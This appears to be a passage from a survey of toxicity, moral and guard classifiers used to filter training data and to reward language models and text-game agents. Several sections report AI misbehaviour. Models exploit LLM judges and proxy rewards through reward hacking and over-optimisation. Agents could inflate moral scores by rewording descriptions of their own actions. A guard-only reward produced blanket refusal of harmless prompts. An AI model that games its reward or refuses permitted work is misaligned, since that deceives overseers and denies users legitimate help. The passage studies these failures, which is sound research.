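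Xu and colleagues trace this to the labels. Crowd-workers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Identity words are also common in toxic comments, because much real abuse is aimed at minorities. A model trained to avoid text that resembles the toxic examples therefore also avoids the dialect and the identity words. This explanation fits the results, but none of the four methods filters a pretraining corpus. The team also acknowledges that part of the damage came from training on news comments and testing on tweets.

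Welbl and colleagues tested a pretraining filter that used Perspective. Their standard model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) as on those about male actors (3.412), but filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. The standard model did no worse on text about these groups, so the new gaps probably come from what Perspective removed.

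The result for dialect is less clear. Filtering raised the loss more for tweets in African-American English than for White-aligned ones, but the standard model already had a higher loss on them (5.53 against 4.77). This dialect makes up only about 0.07% of the documents in C4. Training on fewer documents might hurt performance on such a rare dialect more than on others, whichever documents were removed, and only a control that removed documents at random could rule that out.

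In one comparison, a filtered model's apparent dialect bias seems to have come from Perspective, the classifier used to judge it. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, Perspective flagged at least one continuation from the model filtered at 0.05 as toxic for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the White-aligned ones. Human raters gave that model's continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. The raters saw no sign of the gap in Perspective's scores, though with only 100 samples per group they could have missed a small real difference.

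A small increase in loss can also hide a serious gap. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit for output filters. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, then for a document of n tokens,

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) ÷ n.

Suppose a filter accepts only 1% of texts about female actors. The loss on a 100-token document would rise by at most ln(100) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.046 per token, which looks negligible even though the system would almost never write about female actors. Loss gaps can reveal bias, but a model without them may still be unfair.

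These experiments are good evidence that a classifier's bias can pass into a trained model, at least when the filtering is strong. They are weaker evidence about mild filters such as Dolma's, which removed a much smaller share of its corpus than Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter did. Removing so little may be why Veloso and colleagues found no significant link between toxicity scores and a model's handling of queer slang.

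### When the classifier misses harm

Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite error in *Optimus*, toxic text that a classifier lets through. They fine-tuned chatbots on conversations to which they had added toxic replies. In their harder test, 2,200 of the 22,000 examples were toxic. The toxic replies agreed with a toxic statement, gave a biased opinion about a group, or ignored signs that a user was at risk, for example of self-harm.

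A chatbot based on Llama 2 gave toxic replies to 59.6% of toxic prompts after this training, compared with 13.1% after training on clean conversations. Filtering the training data lowered the rate only to 51.7% with Perspective and 53% with OpenAI's moderation service. The team then replaced each flagged reply with a safe one instead of deleting the example. The table compares each classifier's recall with the toxic replies that remained.

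| Category | Perspective: recall | Perspective: toxic replies | OpenAI: recall | OpenAI: toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a toxic statement | 84.0% | 8.9% | 69.5% | 19.1% |
| Biased opinion | 50.5% | 15.0% | 83.7% | 5.9% |
| Ignoring risk to the user | 19.7% | 31.8% | 36.5% | 34.3% |

With both classifiers, the chatbot was most toxic in the category the classifier was worst at detecting. This pattern can't be due only to some categories being easier for a chatbot to learn. Perspective was better at detecting agreement and OpenAI's service at detecting biased opinions, and in each case the chatbot was less toxic in the category its classifier detected better.

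The full Optimus method adds a stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on pairs of flagged and safe replies to the same message to make the safe one more likely. With Perspective as the classifier, this reduced the share of toxic replies to 7.7%. To test the method with poorer classifiers, the team deliberately cut recall for one category at a time to between 15% and 45%. When they cut recall for biased opinions or ignored risks, the overall rate of toxic replies stayed between 8.2% and 13.9%, close to or below the rate for clean training data. The rate rose to between 28.3% and 46% when they cut recall for agreement with toxic statements, the largest category.

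Mitigation therefore worked for two of the three categories and partly failed for the third. If the classifier catches enough toxic replies, the chatbot can apparently learn from them to avoid similar ones that the classifier misses. The true rates of toxic replies are probably higher than the measured ones, because the classifier that graded the replies detected only about 60% of toxic ones in testing.

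### Why the two errors pass on differently

A toxic text that the classifier misses stays in the training data as an example for the model to imitate. In a small fine-tuning set, a few hundred such texts can affect the model's behavior. If the model learns from them, it produces toxic output, which safety testers look for and later training can correct.

A filter that over-flags a dialect or a group's ordinary conversation removes harmless examples of it from the training data. The resulting model writes clumsy or off-topic text. Toxicity tests don't measure this, so developers will find the problem only if they test the model on that group's language. Penalising toxic replies later won't fix it, because that doesn't restore the missing examples.

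Methods like Optimus could make the effects of over-flagging worse. If the classifier flags a harmless reply in African-American English, DPO trains the chatbot to prefer a substitute, which in one version is always the same apology. This pushes the model away from the dialect, whereas filtering would only remove examples of it from the training data. Cheruvu and colleagues found little loss of conversational quality, but they measured it on chats between crowd-workers playing assigned characters, where a shift away from the dialect could easily go unnoticed.

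Toxic text that a filter misses may even be useful if developers plan to detoxify the model later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Adding 4chan text made the untreated models more toxic, but after the team applied methods for reducing toxicity, the models trained with 4chan text were less toxic than those trained without it. The table gives Perspective-based toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

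| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Steering here means finding the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and shifting the activity away from it. This works badly if that direction overlaps with those for unrelated ideas, because the shift disturbs them too. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement and measure it as the largest absolute cosine between one idea's direction and any other's. In a toy model, entanglement fell as the training data contained more examples of an idea. They argue that a model that has seen more toxic text likewise represents toxicity more distinctly. Consistent with this, a simple classifier detected toxicity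 more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with 4chan text.

The paper calls this a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, which is too strong. The models were small, Perspective was the only judge of toxicity, and strong steering damaged general prediction more in the model trained with 4chan text. 4chan text also differs from the mixture of insults, slang and identity words that a classifier removes from web data. Still, the experiment shows that testing models straight after pretraining can rank them wrongly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a related result for text about AI, where filtering brought only marginal gains to models that had also trained on positive synthetic examples.

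### Lower bias scores and poorer coverage

One recent experiment seems to contradict the finding that filtering harms minority groups. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small models similar to BERT on about 100 million words. Detoxify and a hate-speech classifier labelled 3.39% of the sentences toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the model's measured bias and slightly lowered its performance. Removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences, a control that the other studies lack, lowered performance by the same amount but did not reduce bias nearly as much.

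The random-removal control is especially valuable here because better models tend to have higher bias scores, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine models of this kind. Anything that made a model worse might therefore have appeared to make it fairer. The control shows that lower model quality was not the main cause.

Trhlik et al. measured bias with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which check how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype. An unbiased model would prefer the stereotypical sentence half the time. Welbl et al. and Xu et al. measured how well a model predicts or continues text by and about minority groups. A model could improve on the first measure and get worse on the second. For example, if a filter removes most sentences about Muslims, the model may learn fewer stereotypes about them but also less about them in general.

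Detoxify tends to flag identity words, so the removed sentences probably mentioned minority groups more often than the randomly chosen ones did. This could explain part of the lower bias score. The model may have become less prejudiced, or it may have learned too little about these groups to show a preference. A better control would remove harmless sentences that mention the same groups equally often.

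Another of the team's tests also leaves the cause unclear. They had Llama 3.3, a large language model, rewrite the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning, but bias fell surprisingly little. The stereotypes may come from the sentences' meaning rather than their rude wording, or Llama may have added its own biases, as the team suggests.

A single experiment could test both measures, with random removal of documents as a control and speakers of the dialect as raters. Trhlik and colleagues' models take only about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, so a first attempt would need little computing, although larger models would have to confirm the result. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which studied the filtering of hazardous knowledge, used a design that could be adapted. In the last phase of training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, it replaced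 the documents removed by one filter with others that a word list had flagged but a classifier had then approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. For a toxicity filter, researchers could replace each removed document with a harmless one in the same dialect. If the resulting model handled the dialect as well as an unfiltered model but was less toxic, the earlier damage would have come from losing text in the dialect rather than from losing abusive text.

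## Reinforcement learning experiments with moral classifiers

Besides filtering pretraining data, a moral classifier can directly influence a trained agent's actions. Most experiments of this kind use text adventure games because typed commands resemble the sentences about behaviour that moral classifiers are trained to classify.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that 17.2% of the actions that earn points in expert walkthroughs of their 25 games were immoral. In one game, the player earns points for killing a lizard in a gruesome way. An agent that learns only from points will therefore learn some immoral behavior, and researchers can measure how much of it a classifier prevents.

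### A comic strip as a second reward

The first classifier that researchers reused this way was trained on a children's comic. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) collected 1,387 sentences from *Goofus & Gallant*, a strip in an American magazine in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. They labelled sentences about Gallant "normative", meaning that they fit what society expects, and sentences about Goofus "non-normative". They then fine-tuned the language model BERT on half of the sentences, and it labelled 90.8% of the other half correctly.

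The classifier did much worse on other stories. Its accuracy was 74.1% on sentences from *Plotto*, a 1920s catalogue of story plots. The reported precision and recall imply that about 74% of those sentences had the same label, so always guessing that label would have been about as accurate. Accuracy rose to 83.8% after further training on *Plotto* sentences.

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used the comic-strip classifier, without further training, as a second source of reward. They cite accuracies of 83% and 85% on unfamiliar stories, but in Frazier and colleagues' own tables the classifier reaches that level only after further training.

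The researchers built three small games. In one, Superhero World, the agent can stop a bank robbery quickly by beating an informant and shooting the robber, or more slowly by doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender. In another, Clerk World, the agent plays a postal clerk, earning points for stamping forms and giving up some possible points whenever it helps someone. Crowd-workers wrote three descriptions of every action so that the researchers could not pick wording that suited the classifier.

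The classifier gives each description two numbers, one for each label. In one version of the experiment, the agent learned from

new reward = game reward × (normative score − non-normative score).

In Superhero World, the ordinary agent learned to prefer the short, violent route, while the agent with the new reward almost always took the peaceful one. In Clerk World, the agent with the new reward almost never helped customers. This may be because the formula multiplies points by a moral score, and helping a customer earns no points, so the reward for helping is zero whatever the moral score.

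Another version used policy shaping, which changes how the agent chooses between actions without changing the reward. This agent helped people much more often, but it earned only about 40% of the highest observed score.

The classifier performed poorly on these games. On average, it gave annoying one's teammates a higher score for being normative (0.345) than for being non-normative (0.218), and the same was true of shooting robbers. Walking south scored higher as non-normative (0.365) than as normative (0.279). The wording of the descriptions also affected what agents learned. Al Nahian and colleagues trained agents separately on three sets of descriptions, keeping the actions and their consequences the same. Two sets led to mostly peaceful behaviour in Superhero World. With the third, the classifier mislabelled some actions, and the agent learned a mixture of peaceful and violent ones.

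A year earlier, *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020) had used the classifier to tune the smallest version of GPT-2. GPT-2 continued sentences from stories, and the team increased the training loss whenever the classifier labelled a continuation non-normative. They first trained the classifier further on *Plotto* and on science fiction. The comic-strip classifier transferred so badly to stories about everyday life that they trained a new one for those. The table gives the share of continuations that the classifier and crowd-workers labelled non-normative.

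| Stories | Classifier, before and after tuning | Crowd-workers, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | 64% → 26% | 58% → 23% |
| *Plotto* | 81% → 59% | 73% → 53% |
| Science fiction | 35% → 16% | 27% → 18% |

Crowd-workers saw an improvement on all three tests, so the method worked. On science fiction, however, the share of sentences flagged by the classifier fell by 55%, while the share flagged by crowd-workers fell by only 31%. The classifier flagged more sentences than the crowd-workers did before tuning and fewer afterwards. Training against a classifier can shift its errors in this way, which is a first step towards reward over-optimisation. The other two tests do not show this reversal, but they used only about 50 sentences each.

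### Jiminy Cricket and policy shaping

Jiminy Cricket, by Hendrycks and colleagues, is a far larger test, made up of 25 text adventure games from the 1980s company Infocom. Each game takes a person hours to finish. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every point where something morally significant could happen. For each one, they recorded whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft a 2 and trespassing a 1. They marked an action as bad if it had a bad aspect under at least one of several moral traditions, even if the circumstances might excuse it.

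In these games, a small language model proposes commands and the agent estimates a Q-value for each, which is the total reward it expects to collect from then on if it gives that command. Commands with higher Q-values are more likely to be chosen. Besides the penalty on the game reward, Hendrycks and colleagues tried policy shaping, which lowers the Q-value directly:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ].

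Here c is the situation, a is the action, and f(a) is the immorality score from the classifier trained on ETHICS. The term in square brackets equals 1 if the score is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The team set γ to 10, which is large enough to effectively ban any action that scores above the threshold. They set τ to 0.39, at which the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of harmless commands in a test on the games.

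Suppose an agent is choosing between "attack troll", with a Q-value of 6, and "open window", with a Q-value of 4. The agent picks each command with a probability proportional to e^Q, so without shaping it attacks 88% of the time. If the classifier scores "attack troll" at 0.80 and "open window" at 0.10, shaping subtracts 10 from the attack's Q-value, which drops to −4, and leaves the other at 4. The agent now attacks about once in 3,000 choices.

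Either kind of classifier error can undo this. If the attack scores 0.35, it isn't penalized and its probability returns to 88%. The same happens if the classifier correctly flags the attack but also gives the window 0.45, because both commands then lose 10 and the difference between them is the same as before the penalty.

The table shows the average harm to others per episode, with each bad action weighted by its seriousness, and the share of the available score that the agents earned. The "perfect labels" are the students' annotations.

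| Agent | Harm to others | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward penalty, perfect labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Policy shaping with the classifier reduced harm by 39%. (The paper's text gives 64%, which its table does not support.) With perfect labels, policy shaping reduced harm by 96%, so the classifier achieved about two-fifths of the reduction possible with this method. Its errors account for the remaining 1.77 points of harm per episode. Switching from a reward penalty to policy shaping cut harm by 90% with perfect labels but by only 12% with the classifier, so improving the classifier would have helped far more than improving how it was applied.

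Some of that shortfall comes from missing context rather than poor moral judgement, because the perfect labels depend on what is happening in the game and the classifier receives only the command.

The reduction in harm also varied widely between games. *Starcross* and *Moonmist* account for about half of the total reduction, and harm rose slightly in three other games. Subtracting γ times the classifier's raw score worked less well than using a threshold. With the raw score, harm was 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08%, probably because small differences in the scores of harmless commands distorted the agent's choices.

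Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that an agent can behave better without playing worse, but their agents earned less than 4% of the available score, so this is a weak test. The expert walkthroughs, which earn a full score and avoid most unnecessary wrongdoing, still averaged 14.12 points of harm. An agent good enough to win these games would have to choose between scoring and behaving well much more often.

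### Delphi as a teacher

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, brought Delphi into the same games. Jiang also led the work on Delphi, so this reuse was partly by its own makers. The version they used has 11 billion parameters, too many to run at every step of a game. They instead ran it over transcripts of other games and used its verdicts to train the much smaller model that proposes commands, which has 117 million parameters. Each command in the transcripts counted towards training in proportion to

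1 − (probability that Delphi judges the command bad).

A command with a 90% probability of being bad, according to Delphi, had a tenth of the influence of one with a 0% probability. Using probabilities also meant that the team didn't have to convert Delphi's verbal judgments into numerical scores.

Their agent, GALAD, caused 1.26 harmful events per episode, against 1.48 for Hendrycks and colleagues' policy shaping, and got slightly further in the games. These figures count events without weighting them by seriousness, so they are not comparable with the table above. The 25% reduction reported in the paper is in harm relative to progress, while harm itself fell by 15%. The comparison may understate Delphi's benefit, because GALAD's command model had learned from extra transcripts that encouraged harm. When the older agent's command model learned from the same transcripts without Delphi's weighting,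 its harm rose to 2.16. With perfect labels, GALAD's harm fell to 0.45, so Delphi's errors also added substantially to the harm.

Delphi's training data include the commonsense portion of ETHICS, which Hendrycks and colleagues used to train the earlier classifier. Delphi is therefore not an independent check on that classifier, and the two may share some mistakes.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues also tested the perfect labels. They showed crd-workers 210 moments from the games, each with the 15 turns before it, and collected five judgements per moment. The workers agreed with the students about whether the action was good or bad only 67% of the time. They matched the full label, including who was affected and how seriously, 24% of the time. Some apparent classifier errors in these experiments may therefore be disagreements with the students that many other people share.

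### Later harm and separate scores

Policy shaping penalises an action for what it is and ignores what it leads to. Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in Action*, call this myopic, since an agent that refuses a small wrong may end up where every remaining option is worse. They trained a second network to predict the wrongdoing that follows from an action as well as the action's own cost:

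predicted cost = cost now + discount × predicted cost of the next step.

Suppose each immoral act carries a penalty of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. A lie that leads to no further trouble has a total penalty of 1. Refusing to lie has no immediate penalty, but if it forces the agent to steal on each of the next two turns, the total is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The new agent would prefer the lie, while ordinary policy shaping would forbid it. The weight on morality also rises automatically when the predicted penalty exceeds a set limit and falls when the penalty drops below that limit.

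In the few Jiminy Cricket games the team reports, this agent did less harm than an unconstrained one, though in two of them it also made less progress. Its results depended less on the starting weight than those of an agent with a fixed penalty. But this agent learned from the students' annotations, so the experiment does not test the method with a reused classifier. Mistakes might well do more damage with a reused classifier, because the agent would add the classifier's errors about later actions to its error about the present one.

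Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, split the moral score into several attributes and trained a separate classifier for each. They used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player picks from listed options. The games are labelled for offences such as killing, stealing and deception. The classifiers were trained on the benchmark's own training games, so they are not third-party. Their accuracy averaged 88.8%.

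The agent itself is already trained and does not change. At each choice, the team mixes its preferences with the classifier's:

final probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability.

In one scene, the player can snap a wounded man's neck or take his supplies and leave him alive. If the agent gives killing him a probability of 90% and the classifier gives it 10%, then with α at 0.5 the agent still kills him half the time. This is a much weaker constraint than the near-ban in Jiminy Cricket, but anyone can adjust α without retraining the agent.

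The team tested the method on ten games. The violation figures in the table cover all ethical offences, and 100 is the average for an agent that chooses at random. The agents with test-time shaping and the agent with perfect labels each target one attribute, and their violation figures are averaged across attributes.

| Agent | Game points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.7 | 162 |
| Policy shaping during training | 27.7 | 106 |
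| Test-time shaping, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Test-time shaping, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Perfect labels | 13.1 | 82 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method produces better behaviour than shaping during training. It reduces violations slightly more, but at α = 0.5 it lowers the score by nearly half relative to the ordinary agent, whereas shaping during training lowers it by about 7%. When the classifier alone determines the agent's actions, the agent scores no better than random play. The method does better on particular targets. An agent steered away from deception at α = 0.5 had a deception score of 79, against 98 for the agent shaped during training.

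Separate scores also showed a tradeoff that a single score would have hidden. When killing and physical harm fell, deception and spying tended to rise, and vice versa, probably because the games often offer lying as the alternative to violence.

### The case against a single score

People disagree about whether lying to avoid a killing is wrong, excusable or required. The objection to a classifier that returns one number for "immoral" is that the number leaves out context and gives only one answer where people hold several.

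Delphi has drawn the most criticism on both counts. It can take some context into account if the user types it in. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi calls ignoring a phone call from one's boss bad, but justifiable "if I'm in a meeting". Delphi's makers admitted that it does badly with potentially unlawful acts, and that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

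Other verdicts are hard to connect with any principle. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labelled spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors to the website also got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and its makers added a disclaimer within days. According to Nautilus, Delphi labelled a faecal transplant, an effective medical treatment, as "disgusting" and doing something disgusting as "wrong". An agent that combined these judgments would avoid the treatment.

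*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects to the task itself. Delphi's makers had presented it as a model of descriptive ethics, which reports what people judge to be right or wrong without saying whether they are correct. The paper argues that Delphi is instead "an inconsistent model of normative ethics", one that tells people what is right. The paper also rejects the idea that ethics is a test on which a model can score well.

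Delphi's makers conceded that it reproduces social biases and mainly reflects English-speaking culture in the United States. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), they describe testing it against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and collecting new annotations for a revised model, Delphi+. They defend the project on the grounds that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, so researchers need to study how machines could recognise those consequences. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that millions of people already use AI output to help them make decisions.

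This is a good reason to do the research, but the critique still applies when someone reuses the model to control an agent. An agent whose training or choices depend on the model's verdict can't disagree with it, as a person reading "it's wrong" on a website can, so a description of what American crowd-workers think becomes a rule of conduct. Crowd-workers also disagree with one another. In Ammanabrolu and colleagues' study, pairs of workers gave the same good-or-bad judgement 83% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

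Several teams have tried to restore information that the single score leaves out. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) returns to the comic strip and adds a second task, identifying which social principle an action follows or breaks, which would give a reason for the label. In *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2024) use a small amount of human feedback to adapt an agent to one person's values, and report less immoral behaviour and better play in a variety of Jiminy Cricket games. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) replaces the classifier with written norms from different stakeholders and a formal procedure for weighing arguments between them. People can inspect and dispute these norms, but someone has to write them first, and ready-made classifiers were attractive mainly because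 they avoided that work.

### From games to deployed systems

None of these experiments involved a deployed system. Hendrycks and colleagues strongly discourage using their moral framework in deployment, and Al Nahian and colleagues write that nobody should use models trained in such text environments in real-world settings.

The finding most likely to hold outside these games is that classifier errors make the method less effective. Perfect labels did much better than the reused classifier in Jiminy Cricket, and again when Ammanabrolu and colleagues used a much larger moral model. Real situations are more varied than these games and further from the classifiers' training data, so the gap would probably be wider. The finding that agents can behave better with little loss of progress is much less secure, since it comes from agents that made almost no progress and it did not hold for test-time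 shaping on MACHIAVELLI.

Deployed agents' actions are also harder to score than game commands. A game command is a short phrase with a fixed effect, but an agent that operates software may change a file or run a program, and a moral classifier cannot judge that until something describes it in words. In Al Nahian and colleagues' games, crowd-workers wrote the descriptions, and one set was enough to make a mostly peaceful agent partly violent. An agent that described its own actions and was trained to get a good moral score could raise the score by changing only the description.

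## Reinforcement learning experiments with toxicity and safety classifiers

Language models output text, which a toxicity classifier or guard model can score without the written descriptions the game experiments needed. Researchers have used such scores as rewards for years. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a chatbot whose rewards included the score of a classifier trained on Jigsaw's Toxic Comment dataset. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), the reward was 1 minus the Perspective toxicity score. Scoring the text after every sentence lowered toxicity in fewer training steps than scoring it once at the end. *Let the Models Respond* (2023) reports using a published hate-speech classifier as the reward for chat models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

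Some teams have also evaluated the result with the same classifier that supplied the reward, a version of the circular practice that Hartmann and colleagues criticise. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) used Perspective for both reward and evaluation. More recent work uses guard models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) used WildGuard as the judge during training and tried Qwen3Guard as a robustness check.

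### Why training finds a classifier's errors

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the standard objective for training a language model with a reward:

objective = average reward − λ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from where it started. It is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. The number λ sets the price of drifting. If training reaches the best possible value of this objective, the new probability of each response is proportional to

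starting probability × e^(reward ÷ λ).

Suppose 84% of a model's responses to harmful requests are harmless, mostly refusals, 15% are harmful responses that the classifier flags, and 1% are harmful responses that it misses. With λ at 0.2, the probability of any response with a reward of 1 rises by a factor of e^5, or about 148, relative to one with a reward of 0.

| Response | Reward | Before training | After training |
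|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 84% | 98.7% |
| Harmful and flagged | 0 | 15% | 0.1% |
| Harmful and missed | 1 | 1% | 1.2% |

Training reduces harmful responses from 16% to 1.3% of the model's output. But the unchanged classifier catches only 9% of the harmful responses that remain, compared with 94% before training, because training removed the harm it could detect and left the rest. If the developers also reward helpfulness, so that a missed harmful response gets a reward of 1.3 and a refusal gets 1, the harmful responses that the classifier misses rise to about 5% of all responses. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how a classifier will perform by the end of training.

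Razin and colleagues identify another reason that a reward's accuracy is an incomplete guide to how well it trains a model. Accuracy, as they define it, depends only on whether the reward ranks responses correctly, but training also needs the rewards to differ by enough. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the reward's variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth multiplies this minimum time by ten. A model can therefore improve more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward than with an inaccurate one. The variance also depends on which responses the model tends to write, so a reward that works well for one model may barely improve another.

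### Reward over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of what happens when training continues for too long. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained a language model to raise the proxy's score. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. The gold reward closely followed

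gold reward = d × (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β puts the peak further from the starting model. Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached a higher peak.

In these experiments, the drift penalty helped no more than stopping training early, because the gold reward at a given amount of drift was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

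*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit rule for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data.

Sometimes the reward rises but true quality never does. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, rewarding them whenever a language model judged the answer correct. The problems have known answers, so Wang could check the judge's verdicts. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's answers judged correct rose from 57% to 91%, while the share actually correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a weak 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance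 reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings of judge and model.

Neither study used a toxicity classifier. Such measurements are also harder to make for harmfulness, which has no answer key, so researchers have to rely on the judgments of other models or human annotators.

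### A reward designed to reduce identity bias

Welbl et al. and Xu et al. had found that detoxified models handled text by or about minority groups worse than before. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, tried to prevent this by changing the classifier. They trained BERT on Jigsaw's 1.8 million Civil Comments to do six tasks at once: detect toxicity, identify its type, and recognise mentions of each of four identity categories (gender, religion, race or ethnicity, and sexual orientation). A model that has learned to recognise identities separately should be less likely to treat them as signs of toxicity. The six-task classifier's F1 score for toxicity, which combines precision and recall, was 0.894, compared with 0.766 for a classifier trained on that task alone.

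They then used the toxicity score as the reward to train the smallest GPT-2, with a drift penalty that adjusted automatically to keep the model within a set distance of the original. The table shows how often at least one of 20 continuations scored 0.5 or more on Perspective.

| Prompts | Original GPT-2 | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| Harmless | 23.4% | 0.5% |
| About African Americans | 44.7% | 1.8% |
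| About European Americans | 37.4% | 1.8% |
| About Asian Americans | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| About religious groups | 45.3% | 2.0% |

Toxicity fell for every group, and the gap between African Americans and European Americans disappeared. Perplexity stayed close to its original level for most groups but rose from 71 to 95 on prompts about religion. Without the drift penalty, the model's text broke down into repetition.

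The experiment does not show that the four identity tasks were responsible, because Faal and colleagues never trained GPT-2 with the simpler classifier as its reward. They compared it with the six-task version only as a classifier. Jigsaw also built Perspective, which the evaluation relied on, and supplied the labels behind the reward, so a mistake common to Jigsaw's raters could have affected both. As with Trhlik and colleagues' bias scores, the low figures could also mean that the model's output contains little about a group.

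### Guard models and blanket refusal

A guard model can give a high reward to an unhelpful response, since a refusal is nearly always safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how quickly a model learns this. Alibaba's researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a chatbot with 4 billion parameters, on harmful prompts with two different rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the model's reasoning and its answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. The mixed reward was a score from a separate helpfulness model, capped at −10 for an unsafe response and at −5 for a refusal.

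The researchers graded the results with WildGuard and a much larger general-purpose model, Qwen3-235B, instead of Qwen3Guard, to reduce the risk that the same errors would affect both the reward and the evaluation. These figures are for the mode in which the chatbot answers without reasoning first.

| Training | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
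| Guard-only reward | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Mixed reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts, which a model is often right to refuse, and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the guard-only model must have refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts. Its scores on mathematics and coding tests barely changed, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the problem.

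The mixed reward fixed the refusals, and the report presents it as a success, but the two graders differ on how much harm remains. Qwen3-235B judged about 1.5 times as many responses unsafe as WildGuard did before training (52.5% against 35.3%), and about seven times as many after training with the mixed reward (13.5% against 1.9%). Qwen3-235B may be stricter about borderline answers. The pattern could also arise if WildGuard and Qwen3Guard miss the same harmful responses, because training against one of them would then leave harm that neither can detect.

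### Confident misses and shared errors

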